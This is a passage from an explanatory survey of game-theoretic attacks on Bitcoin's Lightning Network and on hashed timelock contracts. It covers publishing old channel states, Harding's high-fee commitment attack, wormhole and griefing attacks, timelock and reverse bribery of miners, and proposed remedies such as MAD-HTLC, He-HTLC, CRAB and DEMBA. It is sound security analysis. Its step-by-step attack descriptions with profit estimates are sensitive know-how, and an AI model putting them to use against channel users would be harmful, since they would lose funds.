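When the channel is split (5, 5) between Alice and Bob, there is no old split to publish. At (3, 7), Bob profits from punishing Alice if she publishes one. At (1.8, 8.2), he loses 0.2 coins by punishing her because her balance no longer covers the fee, but he still does it because he would lose more by ignoring her. A rational Alice therefore doesn't cheat, but a Byzantine Alice might, and Bob would lose money although he followed the protocol. Honest closing is still practical at this split but no longer weakly immune.

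At (1, 9) it isn't practical either. Punishing Alice would cost Bob 1 coin, but ignoring her would cost him only 0.8, so he lets her keep the money.

If Alice published the old split (3, 7) instead, ignoring her would cost Bob 2 coins and punishing her would cost him only 1, so he would punish her. He would let the theft stand only if the old split gave her less than the fee. Her gain is therefore always smaller than *f* − *a*, which is 1 coin here, and can never exceed the cost of a revocation transaction.

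Collusion resilience does not reveal this problem, because with two parties it is the same as Nash equilibrium, which allows empty threats such as Bob's threat to punish every old split.

A low past balance can also change how an honest party should close a channel. If Bob holds an old split that gives him more than he now owns but less than the fee, Alice should immediately close alone rather than propose a joint closing, which would give him a turn in which to publish the old split. Closing alone helps only if she acts before he does.

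### Minimum balances in practice

Rain and colleagues conclude that a rational party should never let the other party's balance fall below *f*. In a 2023 talk, they reported that their analysis had found no previously unknown attacks. They describe the danger of small balances as folklore in the Lightning community, which their theorem makes precise.

Lightning has a minimum balance, called the channel reserve. Its specification suggests 1% of the channel's total, so that each side "always has something to lose" (quoted in SomberNight, 2020, *Funder's balance can dip back below channel reserve due to race*). A party who contributed nothing to the deposit starts below the reserve and builds it up from incoming payments. While her balance only rises, no old split would give her more than the latest one, so she has nothing to gain by cheating. SomberNight's report describes a flaw in this arrangement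 that lets the channel funder's balance fall below the reserve again.

A 1% reserve doesn't guarantee that the balance covers the fee, because the reserve depends on the size of the channel, while the fee depends on the transaction's size in bytes and how busy the blockchain is. If a revocation transaction costs 10,000 satoshis (a satoshi is a hundred-millionth of a bitcoin), the reserve covers it only in channels of at least 1 million satoshis. In the channel of 10 coins with a fee of 2, a 1% reserve would be 0.1 coins, and the parties would need a 20% reserve to cover the fee.

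Node operators can also choose a smaller reserve. Core Lightning's manual page *hook openchannel* advises them to go below 1% only if they trust the other party. LDK Node, another program for running a Lightning node, adopted a change in April 2026 that permits channels with no reserve (tankyleo, 2026, *Enable 0conf and 0reserve on channels with trusted peers*).

Companies that provide mobile wallets have a reason to want the channel reserve dropped, because they must otherwise keep one in every customer's channel. One argument for dropping it, from the developer discussion *Removing channel reserve for mobile wallet users*, is that a provider with nothing left in a channel could publish an old split of the channel's funds to annoy a customer, but could not steal from her. The provider would have to pay transaction fees and lose future income from her payments, and she could prove publicly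 what it had done.

The closing game only partly supports this argument. If the provider's balance is zero, it risks no coins in the channel by cheating. The customer will punish the provider if the old split gave it at least *f*. If the amount was smaller, she loses less by ignoring the cheating, and the provider could keep it. The fee for publishing the old split, which the game leaves out, may take most or all of that gain.

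Customers can cheat too. In the discussion *Zero fee commitments for mobile wallets* (2025), one developer describes a malicious customer who sends her whole balance to another node she controls, leaving only her reserve at stake in the channel. A provider that waives the reserve for customers it doesn't know gives up even this protection.

### When a revocation transaction recovers too little

The closing game assumes that Bob can claim the whole deposit. Harding (2024) discovered that this was not always true, because a revocation transaction cannot recover money that an old commitment transaction pays to miners as a fee. The attack has four steps:

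1. Mallory opens a channel with Bob and moves 99% of the money to her side.
2. She updates the commitment transaction so that it pays 98% of the channel's money in fees. She then updates it again to restore a normal fee, which cancels the expensive version.
3. She moves 99% of the money to Bob's side.
4. She publishes the cancelled version.

Bob keeps the 1% that this version gives him and may recover another 1% from Mallory. Whoever mines the transaction gets the other 98%. To profit, Mallory has to mine it herself or share the proceeds with a miner. Harding estimated that she could rent enough computing power for about $50,000 more than she would earn in ordinary block rewards. If she attacked 3,000 channels worth $1,000 each, she could make $2.89 million within a day.

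If the old version pays a fee of φ, Bob ends up with *a* + *b* − φ − *f* after punishing Mallory, instead of *a* + *b* − *f*. A reserve of *f* is therefore not enough to protect him. Whether he is protected depends on the largest fee he has ever agreed to put in a commitment transaction.

Three of the four major Lightning programs were vulnerable with their default settings. Their developers fixed the worst version of the flaw during 2024 by limiting the fees a node will accept, and Harding disclosed the flaw publicly that December. The fourth program, Core Lightning, already had such a limit, though operators could turn it off.

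A milder version of the attack remains, because fees fluctuate naturally and honest users can end up with an old transaction that pays a high fee. Harding gives an example in which the fee is about 100,000 satoshis. With a reserve of 1%, the victim recovers 10,000 satoshis in a channel of 1 million, so the attack can still pay. In a channel of 10 million, the victim recovers 100,000 and the attacker gains nothing. Commitment transactions with a fixed fee would remove the problem completely. Developers also discussed other complete fixes, including one in which a node would record the highest fee it had accepted and reject any payment that left the other party with too little to cover it. They preferred fixed fees because this alternative would make channels less convenient.

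Mallory can also publish the expensive transaction out of spite and let any miner collect the fee. In the worst case, Bob loses 98 coins for each coin she loses, and Harding doubts that losing 1% would deter someone who wants to do this.

### A payment through three intermediaries

Closing involves only two parties, so nobody can form a coalition against a third. A payment through intermediaries allows this. Suppose Alice wants to send 100 coins to Erin through Bob, Carol and Dave, who each charge 1 coin. The payment begins with a locking phase:

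1. Erin picks a secret and sends Alice its hash.
2. Alice locks 103 coins in a hashed timelock contract (HTLC) with Bob.
3. Bob locks 102 coins in a contract with Carol.
4. Carol locks 101 coins in a contract with Dave.
5. Dave locks 100 coins in a contract with Erin.

All four contracts use the same hash, and each expires earlier than the one before it. In the unlocking phase, the secret travels in the opposite direction. Erin shows it to Dave and collects 100 coins. Dave uses it to collect 101 from Carol, Carol collects 102 from Bob, and Bob collects 103 from Alice. Each intermediary earns 1 coin.

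As with a single intermediary, none of the three gains by dropping out, as long as they act separately.

### The wormhole attack

In the wormhole attack, Bob and Dave collude to cheat Carol. The payment proceeds as usual until Erin has shown Dave the secret and collected her 100 coins. Dave then sends the secret privately to Bob instead of using it to collect 101 coins from Carol, and Bob uses it to collect 103 coins from Alice. Carol never sees the secret. Her contract with Dave expires and returns her 101 coins, and Bob's contract with her expires and returns his 102.

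Bob has received 103 coins and Dave has paid 100, so together they have earned 3 coins instead of 2. The extra coin is the fee Carol should have received, and she earned nothing for locking up 101 coins.

Rain and colleagues give the following utilities, where ρ is the benefit Alice and Erin each get from the payment and ε is the cost of having coins locked until a contract expires.

| | Honest payment | Wormhole attack |
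|---|---|---|
| Alice | ρ | ρ |
| Bob | 1 | 103 − ε |
| Carol | 1 | −ε |
| Dave | 1 | −100 |
| Erin | ρ | ρ |

To show that honest play isn't collusion resilient, they need a group whose total utility rises when it deviates. Bob and Dave are the obvious group, but Erin also knows the secret and could in principle tell Carol. The proof therefore includes Erin, which leaves only Alice and Carol outside the group, and neither of them can stop the attack. The group's total is

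1 + 1 + ρ = 2 + ρ if everyone is honest, and

(103 − ε) − 100 + ρ = 3 − ε + ρ if it attacks.

The total rises by 1 − ε, so honest play fails the test. Erin doesn't have to know about the plan. She only has to show the secret to Dave and nobody else, as she normally would.

Dave is short 100 coins until Bob compensates him. If Bob sends him 101.5 coins, each earns 1.5 coins, more than the 1 coin from honest play. Dave doesn't need to trust Bob if one person controls both nodes, and someone who owns many nodes is more likely to have two on the same route. The attack is also more profitable when there are more intermediaries between Bob and Dave, because the attackers take all the intermediaries' fees.

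Zappalà and colleagues missed the wormhole attack in an earlier analysis. They modelled routed payments without fees, remarked that fees would not change the solution, and concluded that the protocol was resilient to coalitions and weakly immune. Their game had a single intermediary, but the attack needs at least three, two that collude and one that they cheat. They also assigned everyone a utility of zero when a payment failed, which leaves out the cost of having money locked up.

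### Griefing

That cost is the basis of the griefing attack, in which somebody refuses to continue so that other people's money stays locked. Erin can wait until all four contracts are in place and then never reveal the secret. Alice, Bob, Carol and Dave get their money back only when the contracts expire. A payment of 100 coins then ties up 406, none of them Erin's. If the deadlines are 40 blocks apart, Alice's coins stay locked for 160 blocks, or more than a day.

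Honest routing is not weakly immune. In any strategy that leads to an honest payment, Alice locks 103 coins after she receives the hash. If Bob then does nothing, Alice's utility is −ε, which is below zero even though she followed the protocol.

In the model, ε is smaller than any amount of money, so this is the mildest possible failure. One delayed payment may be only a nuisance, but an attacker can repeat the delay to keep a channel blocked, which developers call channel jamming. Intermediaries then lose fees, because they need available coins to earn them. The attacker can jam a channel by sending payments through it to another node of her own and leaving them unfinished. Since intermediaries receive fees only when a payment succeeds, this costs her little money, although her own coins are also locked for a while.

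She doesn't need large payments. According to Harding, a channel can hold at most 483 unfinished payments in each direction, so enough small ones would fill it. Some programs set a much lower limit to defend against another attack, in which someone adds many small payments to enlarge the commitment transaction and raise the fee the victim would have to pay. Harding mentions a limit of 10 in each direction, which protects the victim from the high fee but lets an attacker block one direction of the channel with only 10 payments.

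### Separate secrets in Fulgor

The wormhole works because one secret opens every contract on the route. Fulgor, a protocol that Malavolta and colleagues published in 2017, gives each contract its own secret. In the version that Rain and colleagues analyse, Alice picks four random numbers, *x*₁ to *x*₄, and uses them as follows:

| Contract | Number that opens it | Number the recipient gets from Alice |
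|---|---|---|
| Alice to Bob | *x*₁ | *x*₂ |
| Bob to Carol | *x*₁ + *x*₂ | *x*₃ |
| Carol to Dave | *x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₃ | *x*₄ |
| Dave to Erin | *x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₃ + *x*₄ | the whole sum |

Suppose the four numbers are 5, 8, 2 and 6. Erin opens her contract with 21, which reveals the number to Dave. He subtracts his 6 and opens his contract with 15. Carol subtracts 2 and gets 13, and Bob subtracts 8 and gets 5.

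If Dave skips Carol and sends Bob both 21 and 6, Bob can subtract 6 and his own 8 to get 7, the sum of *x*₁ and *x*₃. He needs *x*₁ alone, but only Alice and Carol know *x*₃. He could guess it with numbers this small, but real ones are far too large to guess. He therefore cannot collect Alice's coins unless Carol takes part, which she does by collecting her own payment.

The intermediaries need assurance that Alice has chosen the numbers correctly. Otherwise Carol might pay Dave and then find that subtracting 2 doesn't open her contract with Bob. Alice therefore sends each intermediary a zero-knowledge proof that the numbers are consistent, without revealing the ones that intermediary shouldn't know.

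Separate secrets do not help against griefing. Alice still has to lock her coins before Bob acts, and he can still choose not to act. Her utility is again −ε, so Fulgor isn't weakly immune either.

It is hard to know how often anyone has used the wormhole attack on Lightning, because the colluders pass the secret privately and the intermediary they cheat sees only what looks like a failed payment. A lack of reported cases would therefore be weak evidence that nobody has tried it. The attack remains possible on any route that uses the same hash throughout.

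### Remedies for griefing

One approach is to make the person who causes the delay compensate those who have to wait. *4-Swap* (Singh and Mandal, 2025) reviews several such schemes for atomic swaps, in which two people use HTLCs to exchange coins on different blockchains. In one scheme, Alice and Bob each lock a premium in addition to their coins. If Bob leaves after Alice has locked her coins, she gets his premium. If both have locked their coins and Alice then refuses to finish, each gets the other's premium. Alice's premium is larger, so with premiums of 3 and 1 coins, she loses a net 2 coins.

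This allows a new form of griefing, because one person can leave after the other has locked a premium but before either has locked the coins for the exchange. The scheme also needs six transactions instead of four. Singh and Mandal propose a protocol that needs only four, because it puts each person's coins and the other's premium in the same transaction. They prove that rational parties complete the exchange, assuming that losing any premium is worse for them than missing out on the exchange.

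In the routing game, any compensation would outweigh the infinitesimal cost of waiting, but compensation is harder to arrange on a route than between two people. If Erin never reveals the secret, she would owe something to Alice, Bob, Carol and Dave, and only Dave has a channel with her. It would also make sense for her to owe more the longer she waits. *Garbled Circuit and Channel Jamming*, a post on a developers' mailing list, quotes a description of such charges as the "holy grail" and explains that they are difficult partly because the nodes share no universal clock. It suggests that garbled circuits, a technique for computing with encrypted inputs, might be used to build the remedy into the contracts.

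The other main approach relies on reputation. *Project Updates*, a page that tracks one such project, describes a design in which a node considers a peer's reputation before forwarding a payment to it. Carol would check Dave's past behaviour before locking coins in a contract with him, because people further along the route can hold the payment up. Griefing would still be possible, so honest routing would still fail weak immunity, but an attacker would first have to spend time and money behaving well.

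Developers had simulation results for a jamming remedy by October 2025, according to Bitcoin Optech's *Newsletter #377 Recap* (2025). Jamming was still unsolved in August 2026, when Bitcoin Optech's *Newsletter #418 Recap* (2026) covered a proposal to solve it with another type of contract.

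## What happens to payment contracts when miners take bribes?

Rain and colleagues assumed that miners are honest, so in their analysis Bob can always get a valid claim or revocation transaction into a block in time. Bitcoin's rules don't guarantee this, because miners can choose which valid transactions to include. In an attack called timelock bribing, someone pays miners to leave out a valid transaction until a deadline passes and a rival transaction becomes valid.

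### Why miners would wait for the deadline

Suppose Alice owes Bob 10 million satoshis (0.1 BTC) and has locked them in an HTLC. Bob broadcasts his claim, which reveals the secret and offers miners a fee. To keep the money, Alice broadcasts her refund transaction at the same time and offers a much higher fee. Miners cannot include the refund before the deadline, or at all if Bob's claim gets into a block first.

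*MAD-HTLC* (Tsabary, Yechieli and colleagues, 2020) analyses this situation as a game between miners. In its simplified blockchain, each block has room for one transaction, and a miner with a share λ of the computing power finds each block with probability λ. Ordinary transactions pay a fee of *f*, Bob's claim pays *g*, and Alice's refund pays *r*, the highest of the three. The game lasts *T* blocks, and the refund becomes valid in the last one.

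Backward induction starts with that last block. If the contract is still open, whoever finds the block includes the refund, because it pays most.

The miner who finds the block before that has a choice. Including Bob's claim pays *g* now, but leaves only an ordinary fee to be earned in the last block, so the miner can expect *g* + λ*f* in total. Including an ordinary transaction pays only *f* now but keeps the refund available, for an expected total of *f* + λ*r*. Waiting is therefore better if

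*r* > (*g* − *f*)/λ + *f*.

The smallest miner needs the largest bribe because it is the least likely to collect it. If Alice satisfies the condition for that miner, all the others prefer to wait too. Two blocks before the deadline, the miner who finds the block therefore knows that nobody will include Bob's claim in the next one. The miner expects the same fee from that next block whatever it does now, so the condition does not change. The same reasoning applies to every earlier block, so no miner ever includes Bob's claim.

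### The price of a bribe

Suppose ordinary transactions pay 1,000 satoshis, Bob offers 1,500, and the smallest miner has 1% of the computing power. Alice has to offer more than 500/0.01 + 1,000 = 51,000 satoshis. At that price, the smallest miner gives up 500 satoshis for a 1% chance of an extra 50,000, so it breaks even. Alice keeps about 9.95 million of the 10 million satoshis she owes.

Tsabary and colleagues calculated what such an attack would have cost on real contracts, again assuming that the smallest miner had 1% of the mining power. For one Lightning channel, a bribe of about $2 could have earned the attacker more than $25,000.

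The formula does not contain *T*, so a later deadline does not protect Bob. An earlier analysis by Winzer, Herd and Faust (2019) had left open the possibility that it would. According to Tsabary and colleagues, that analysis found a fairly small bribe that makes waiting a Nash equilibrium, but refusing the bribe is then an equilibrium too. Winzer and colleagues therefore also calculated the bribe needed to make each miner wait whatever the others do, which grows exponentially with the timeout. A miner with 10% of the mining power who expects everyone else to include Bob's claim can collect the bribe only by finding all the remaining blocks itself, and each additional block makes this ten times less likely. In the later analysis, miners know one another's incentives, so none expects the others to include the claim.

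Winzer and colleagues' attack also needed a bribing contract, which Ethereum's programming language allows but Bitcoin's did not. Alice's bribe is only a transaction fee, so it works on Bitcoin too.

The result depends heavily on the smallest miner's share of the mining power. If that share were 0.01%, Alice would have to offer about 5 million satoshis, half of what is at stake. At 0.001%, she would need about 50 million, more than the contract contains. She could still try to bribe the larger miners and hope that the smallest found no block before the deadline, but she could no longer be sure of success.

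Bob can also defend himself by offering a higher fee from the start. Alice will not bid more than the contract is worth, so a fee of about 101,000 satoshis, or 1% of the contract's value, would stop her from persuading the smallest miner to wait. That is a hundred times the ordinary fee, and larger miners might still wait. Bob could instead raise his fee only if his claim gets stuck. In a mailing-list discussion also titled *MAD-HTLC*, ZmnSCPxj (2020) noted that Lightning software could do this gradually and automatically during its default delay of 144 blocks, about a day.

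Bitcoin's standard software did not support the attack. It discarded transactions that were not yet valid, and when two transactions conflicted, it kept the one that arrived first. Tsabary and colleagues changed both behaviours with 150 lines of code.

### MAD-HTLC: letting miners take everything

The designers of the HTLC did not account for miners. Tsabary and colleagues' replacement, MAD-HTLC (short for "mutual assured destruction"), uses the miners' greed to punish Alice.

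The contract uses two secrets. Bob reveals the payment secret to claim the money, as before, but Alice must now reveal her refund secret to get it back after the deadline. Anyone who knows both secrets can take the money at any time.

If Alice tries to bribe miners with a high refund fee, her transaction reveals the refund secret. Bob's pending claim has already revealed the payment secret. A miner can use both secrets to take all 10 million satoshis instead of accepting Alice's fee of 51,000, so Alice gains nothing by offering the bribe.

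The payer might publish her secret anyway out of spite, since that would cost Bob his money. MAD-HTLC so also requires her to lock some collateral, which can be as small as a transaction fee. She can withdraw it after the deadline, but miners who know both secrets can take it first. Decentralized Thoughts (2022) explains that she can withdraw the collateral without revealing her secret, because she must be able to recover it after Bob has been paid.

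Tsabary and colleagues proved that following this protocol is in everyone's interest, provided that neither Alice nor Bob mines or colludes with a miner. They knew that the contract was otherwise vulnerable, since a payer who mined could, for instance, use both secrets to confiscate the money herself. But they considered this a lesser danger because acquiring mining power or arranging to collude would cost far more than a simple bribe.

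### Reverse bribery

Alice doesn't need mining power if a miner approaches her. Wadhwa, Stöter and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *He-HTLC* that MAD-HTLC's security argument covers only passive miners, who choose among the transactions that others send them. The paper's conference slides (2023) use the term "actively rational" for miners who also make offers of their own.

Suppose the contract holds 100 coins for Bob and 1 coin of Alice's collateral. If everyone follows the protocol, Bob gets his 100 coins, Alice gets her 1 coin back, and a miner earns a small fee. But once Bob has broadcast his claim, a miner can offer Alice 50 coins for her refund secret. The miner then takes all 101 coins, leaving Bob with nothing, and keeps 51 after paying Alice. Both she and the miner are much better off than if they had followed the protocol.

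The two of them need not trust each other. Awathare (2025), in *Decentralized Exchange that Mitigate a Bribery Attack*, describes how they can make the exchange:

1. Alice writes the transaction that gives Bob's money to the miner. She sends the miner only its hash, with a proof that the hidden transaction is correct.
2. The miner searches for a valid block that contains this hash and a payment to Alice from the block reward. The search works because the proof of work covers only a fingerprint of the block's transactions.
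3. The miner sends the unfinished block to Alice, who checks it, inserts the missing transaction and broadcasts the result.

Neither can cheat the other, because the block that pays Alice is the same one that pays the miner.

Wadhwa and colleagues describe three versions of reverse bribery. In the success-dependent version, the miner pays only if it gets the money, while in the success-independent version it pays either way. A hybrid version combines reverse bribery with delaying Bob's claim. Awathare argues that Alice can earn even more than in these attacks. Since she completes the block, she can refuse to do so unless she gets nearly everything, which would earn her almost as much as bribing miners in an ordinary HTLC.

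### He-HTLC and Rapidash: destroying the money

In MAD-HTLC, a miner can afford to bribe Alice because it can confiscate Bob's money. He-HTLC destroys the money instead, so the miner can't use it to fund the bribe.

Alice locks a payment of, say, 100 coins together with 10 coins of her own as collateral. If Bob reveals the payment secret, he gets the 100 and Alice gets the 10. If he does not, Alice can reveal the refund secret after the deadline, which moves all 110 coins to a second contract, and she must wait a fixed number of blocks before she can withdraw them. During that time, a miner who knows both secrets can take the 10 coins of collateral, and the contract destroys, or "burns", the other 100.

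A miner who colludes with Alice can therefore confiscate only 10 coins. Alice would have received those 10 coins anyway by letting Bob claim his payment, so she and the miner cannot split them in a way that leaves both better off.

Alice could still bribe miners not to punish her during the waiting period and then withdraw all 110 coins. But any miner who finds a block in that period could take the collateral instead, so a longer wait makes the bribe more expensive. Awathare reports that Wadhwa and colleagues prove that a suitable waiting period prevents this bribe. The collateral must also be smaller than the payment, because otherwise Bob might gain by colluding with a miner to confiscate it.

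Rapidash, which Chung and colleagues published in 2022, uses a similar two-step refund and extends the idea to atomic swaps. According to Singh and Mandal, it resists ordinary and reverse bribery. But a swap takes six transactions, and one person can still lock up another's coins by abandoning the exchange.

### The swap designs of 2025

Bribery can be especially costly to the victim when two people swap coins across blockchains. Suppose Bob holds the secret and uses it to claim Alice's coins. Alice sees the secret in his pending transaction and uses it to claim his coins on the other blockchain. If she also bribes miners to ignore his claim until her refund becomes valid, she ends up with both sets of coins.

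Singh and Mandal's 4-Swap, whose premiums against griefing were described earlier, deals with this by using MAD-HTLC's confiscation on both blockchains. They explicitly exclude reverse bribery from their model, although it was already known to break MAD-HTLC. They gave up Rapidash's protection against reverse bribery to get fewer transactions and resistance to griefing. None of the five swap protocols they compare resists all of griefing, bribery and reverse bribery.

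Awathare identified a different omission in He-HTLC, which considers collusion between a miner and either Alice or Bob, but not collusion among miners at the expense of both. Suppose Bob broadcasts his claim and the miners all ignore it. After the deadline, Alice asks for a refund and reveals her secret. A miner takes her 10 coins of collateral and shares them with the miners who helped, and the contract burns Bob's 100. Alice and Bob both lose money although neither tried to cheat.

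This attack works only if Alice requests the refund while Bob's claim is waiting. If she has seen his claim, she has good reason not to make the request. The attack is therefore more dangerous to people who do not watch the mempool, or whom the miners can keep from seeing it.

Awathare's own protocol, DEMBA, prevents miners from confiscating anything as long as Alice and Bob follow the rules. Both lock collateral, and each recovers it by revealing a secret that commits them to an outcome. Bob has two secrets, one that awards him the payment and one that returns it to Alice. If Alice bribes miners to suppress his first message, he can punish her by revealing both secrets, which makes the contract burn the payment. On Bitcoin, claiming a payment cost 42% less with DEMBA than with MAD-HTLC, but 17% more than with He-HTLC.

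### The bribing war in a Lightning channel

Burning money deters cheating but does not compensate the victim. A payment channel can do both, because publishing an old split of the channel's funds proves who cheated. *Securing Lightning Channels against Rational Miners* (Aumayr, Avarikioti and colleagues, 2024) examines whether Lightning's punishment still works when miners accept bribes.

Suppose a channel contains 10 coins that Alice and Bob can use for payments, plus a reserve of 0.1 coins for each of them. Alice has paid all 10 coins to Bob, so she owns only her reserve. She then publishes the original split, in which the 10 coins were hers. Bob broadcasts a revocation transaction to take them back. Alice cannot spend the coins until the timelock expires, but she can already broadcast a transaction that will spend them after that and offer miners a higher fee than Bob does.

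Bob can respond by raising his fee. Alice raises hers again, and this "bribing war" continues until both offer the full 10 coins. At equal fees, miners prefer Bob's transaction because it pays immediately. Alice ends up with nothing, whereas closing honestly would have left her with 0.1 coins. She can foresee this, so she publishes the latest split. Aumayr and colleagues prove that this is a subgame perfect equilibrium.

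The proof requires both parties to keep some money in the channel, because without this reserve Alice would have nothing to lose by trying to cheat. Some wallet providers want channels without reserves, which would therefore lack this protection.

This defence also requires Bob to watch the mempool. If he watches only the blockchain, he will not see Alice's offer, and she can win by slightly outbidding him. Aumayr and colleagues consider constant monitoring unrealistic. They cite Joseph Bonneau's earlier objection that a defence based on counter-bribes would change Bitcoin's security model, since everyone who receives bitcoin would have to watch for bribes and be ready to respond.

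A Byzantine Alice can harm Bob even if he is watchful. She can offer the miners her reserve as well, 10.1 coins in all, and Bob has to match that to win. He recovers the money from the channel but has to pay it to the miners, which leaves him 10 coins poorer. Alice loses only the 0.1 coins she owned, so the griefing factor is 100.

Lightning's security against Byzantine users therefore relies on miners being honest. The proof allows for rational miners, who may take bribes, only if both users are rational.

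### CRAB and Sleepy CRAB

Aumayr and colleagues propose a channel called CRAB (Channel Resistant Against Bribery), which gives miners a reason to punish a cheater by letting them take the cheater's collateral. Alice and Bob each add collateral of *c* coins to the *v* coins they use for payments. If Alice publishes an old split, Bob's revocation transaction returns the payment money to him and reveals a secret that any miner can use to take Alice's collateral at once. Bob no longer has to watch for bribes, although he still has to notice the old split and respond.

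A miner with a share λ of the computing power can take *c* coins now or wait for a bribe of at most *v*. It will collect the bribe only if it finds the first block after the timelock expires, so waiting is worth about λ*v*. The miner therefore punishes Alice if

*c* > λ*v*.

Collateral of *v*/2 is enough as long as no miner has more than half the computing power, and Bitcoin itself is insecure if one does. For very small miners, who expect to find less than one block before the deadline, *c* has to exceed *v* divided by the number of blocks in the timelock. Collateral of *v*/2 is also enough for them if the timelock is at least three blocks.

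A Byzantine Alice can add her own collateral to the bribe. The condition for a miner with half the mining power then becomes *c* > (*v* + *c*)/2, so *c* must exceed *v*.

To make 10 coins available for payments, Alice and Bob must lock 20 coins to be protected against rational partners, or 30 to be protected against Byzantine ones as well. A Lightning channel with a 1% reserve on each side needs only about 10.2. Aumayr and colleagues assume that even a Byzantine party pays bribes only with coins from the channel. If Alice had a rich sponsor who wanted to hurt Bob, no fixed amount of collateral would be enough.

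Sleepy CRAB lets Bob go offline. Before he leaves, he publishes the secret that cancels the most recent outdated split. Miners can derive all earlier secrets from it but no later ones, so they can punish Alice if she publishes any old split while he is away. Bob collects his share when he returns. The published data is about 600 bytes, which would have cost around $1.13 at the prices the paper uses. Several hundred users could share one transaction. Sleepy CRAB requires the same collateral as CRAB.

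Aumayr and colleagues tested CRAB's transactions on a Bitcoin test network. Publishing an old split and punishing it cost about $1.22 in total fees, compared with $0.97 in Lightning. They left payments through several channels to future work, so CRAB protects the balances in a channel but does not by itself remove the danger to HTLCs.

### Miners who take the best fee now

Bribery looks cheap in the first of these models because every miner plans ahead. A myopic miner takes the best fee available in the current block, so it will include Bob's claim if it finds a block before the deadline, which ends the attack. Tsabary and colleagues noted that with some myopic miners, the attack's chance of success falls exponentially as the timeout increases, but left the details to others.

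Avarikioti, Fuchsbauer and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Composable Game-Theoretic Framework for Blockchains* that a miner with a tiny share of the computing power has good reason to be myopic, because it probably won't find another block in time to collect a bribe. One such miner makes little difference, but many of them together may find a block fairly often.

In one of their examples, myopic miners have 20% of the power and three other miners have 10%, 30% and 40%. Alice offers 25 times Bob's fee, and the deadline is 8 blocks away. The two larger miners ignore Bob's claim from the start. The 10% miner would include it in the first three blocks, because the bribe is still too uncertain, but would ignore it in the last five. The attack succeeds only if miners who are ignoring the claim find all 8 blocks, and the probability of that is

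0.7³ × 0.8⁵ ≈ 11%.

Avarikioti and colleagues estimate that myopic miners hold 2% of Bitcoin's computing power. They find that with a timelock of 144 blocks, Bob is safe from bribes of less than about 36 times his fee.

A simpler calculation gives only half that number. A miner who finds the first block can include Bob's claim or leave it out. Leaving it out is useful only if no myopic miner finds any of the next 143 blocks, and the probability of that is 0.98¹⁴³, or about 5.6%. Even a miner who was sure to receive the whole bribe in that case would want at least

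1/0.98¹⁴³ ≈ 18

times Bob's fee.

But a bribe in the form of a transaction fee goes only to the miner who finds the block at the deadline. According to Avarikioti and colleagues, the worst distribution for Bob is one in which two miners have 49% of the power each. Either of them would then have only a 49% chance of finding that block, even if the attack succeeded. The bribe would have to be at least

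1/(0.98¹⁴³ × 0.49) ≈ 36.7

times Bob's fee to make waiting worthwhile. Smaller bribes fail from the first block, because no miner is large enough to find them attractive.

The lower figure of 18 still matters because it holds however Alice distributes the money. Avarikioti and colleagues note that BitVM, a newer technique for running complex contracts on Bitcoin, allows other ways of paying bribes.

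The 2% estimate is crude, since it is the share of computing power that a mining statistics website labels "Other". If only the 0.5% labelled "Unknown" is myopic, the limit falls from 36 to about 4. The claim that two equal miners are the worst case also rests on an informal argument.

To protect 1 BTC under the 2% estimate, Bob must be willing to pay a fee of about 0.028 BTC. If he offers less, a bribe can tempt some miners, but its chance of success is at most 0.98¹⁴⁴, or about 5.5%. Miners collect Alice's fee only if her refund gets into a block, so a failed attempt may cost her very little, and even a small chance of keeping 1 BTC could tempt her.

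Myopic miners also reduce the collateral that CRAB needs. Without them, the model by Avarikioti and colleagues still requires just over half the channel's capacity. With 2% myopic mining power and a timelock of 144 blocks, their theorem implies that about 2.8% of the capacity is enough against a rational partner. In a channel of 10 coins, each party would lock about 0.28 coins instead of just over 5. At 0.5% myopic power, each would lock about 2.5 coins.

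### When everyone knows who makes the next block

Bitcoin miners cannot know who will find the next block. Some proof-of-stake blockchains, including Ethereum, publish a schedule of block creators in advance. Avarikioti and colleagues compare the two systems and find that a public schedule can help the briber.

If Alice can see which validators will create the blocks up to the deadline, she only has to bribe them. Each will ignore Bob's claim if guaranteed slightly more than the fee Bob offers. For example, if three validators create all the blocks, just over three times Bob's fee is enough. Nobody has to take a risk, because everyone can see from the schedule whether the bribe covers all three. If a myopic validator is due to create a block before the deadline, everyone knows in advance that the attack will fail.

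Without a schedule, Alice has to compensate miners for the risk that the attack will fail or that somebody else will collect the bribe. This makes bribery more expensive, especially if the timelock is long. Avarikioti and colleagues use Bitcoin's distribution of computing power and the 2% estimate to calculate that, for timelocks of at least 139 blocks, censorship is no more likely with unpredictable block creators than with a public schedule, however large the bribe. Lightning's usual timelock of 144 blocks is just long enough. The comparison assumes that the schedule covers the whole timelock.

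CRAB can also work with a public schedule. Alice has to offer every scheduled validator more than the collateral they could take by punishing her. If the collateral is *v*/2, bribing two different validators would use up the *v* coins she could gain.

### The lack of reported attacks

Aumayr and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the Bitcoin community had not reported any timelock bribing. They caution that such bribing is hard to trace, because the blockchain does not record the transactions that miners leave out. Someone looking only at the blockchain would see an ordinary refund with an unusually high fee.

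However, the attack would be easier to notice than the wormhole attack, because the victim loses money they tried to claim and knows when they tried. Anyone who records the mempool could also see a public bribe, or a claim that miners ignored for hours despite an adequate fee. The lack of reports is therefore reasonable evidence that nobody has carried out such attacks on a large scale.

It is much weaker evidence that miners would refuse a bribe. Miners never see the offer if their software discards refunds that are not yet valid. There are also few opportunities, since most Lightning payments never put an HTLC on the blockchain. Tsabary and colleagues expected miners to work harder at maximising fees as their other income shrank, and observed that maximising fees was already common on Ethereum.

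Alice could try to avoid detection by making her offer privately. Some services already let users send a Bitcoin transaction to one particular miner. But a miner who has not heard about the bribe will include Bob's claim. If the participating miners have 80% of the computing power, they have about an 11% chance of finding 10 blocks in a row, but practically no chance of finding 144. A secret bribe is therefore a realistic threat mainly when Bob makes his claim shortly before the deadline.

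## Can blockchain consensus work when validators are rational instead of honest?

A blockchain can reach consensus with fewer honest validators than the classical limit requires if enough of the others are rational. In a partially synchronous network, the classical theorem requires 67 honest validators out of 100. Newer protocols require 51, 34 or none, but every protocol that lowers the requirement adds assumptions about the network, the money involved or the behaviour of users.

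### Spending the same coins twice

Suppose Alice wants to buy a car from Bob and a boat from Carol with the same 1,000 coins. She needs two conflicting blocks, one paying Bob and one paying Carol, and each seller has to believe the payment is final.

In many proof-of-stake blockchains, a block becomes final once it has a quorum certificate, a collection of signatures from just over two-thirds of the validators. With 100 validators, a certificate needs 67 signatures. Certificates for two conflicting blocks would contain 134 signatures, so at least 34 validators must have signed both. Honest validators never sign conflicting blocks, which is called equivocation, so 33 Byzantine validators are too few for a double-spend.

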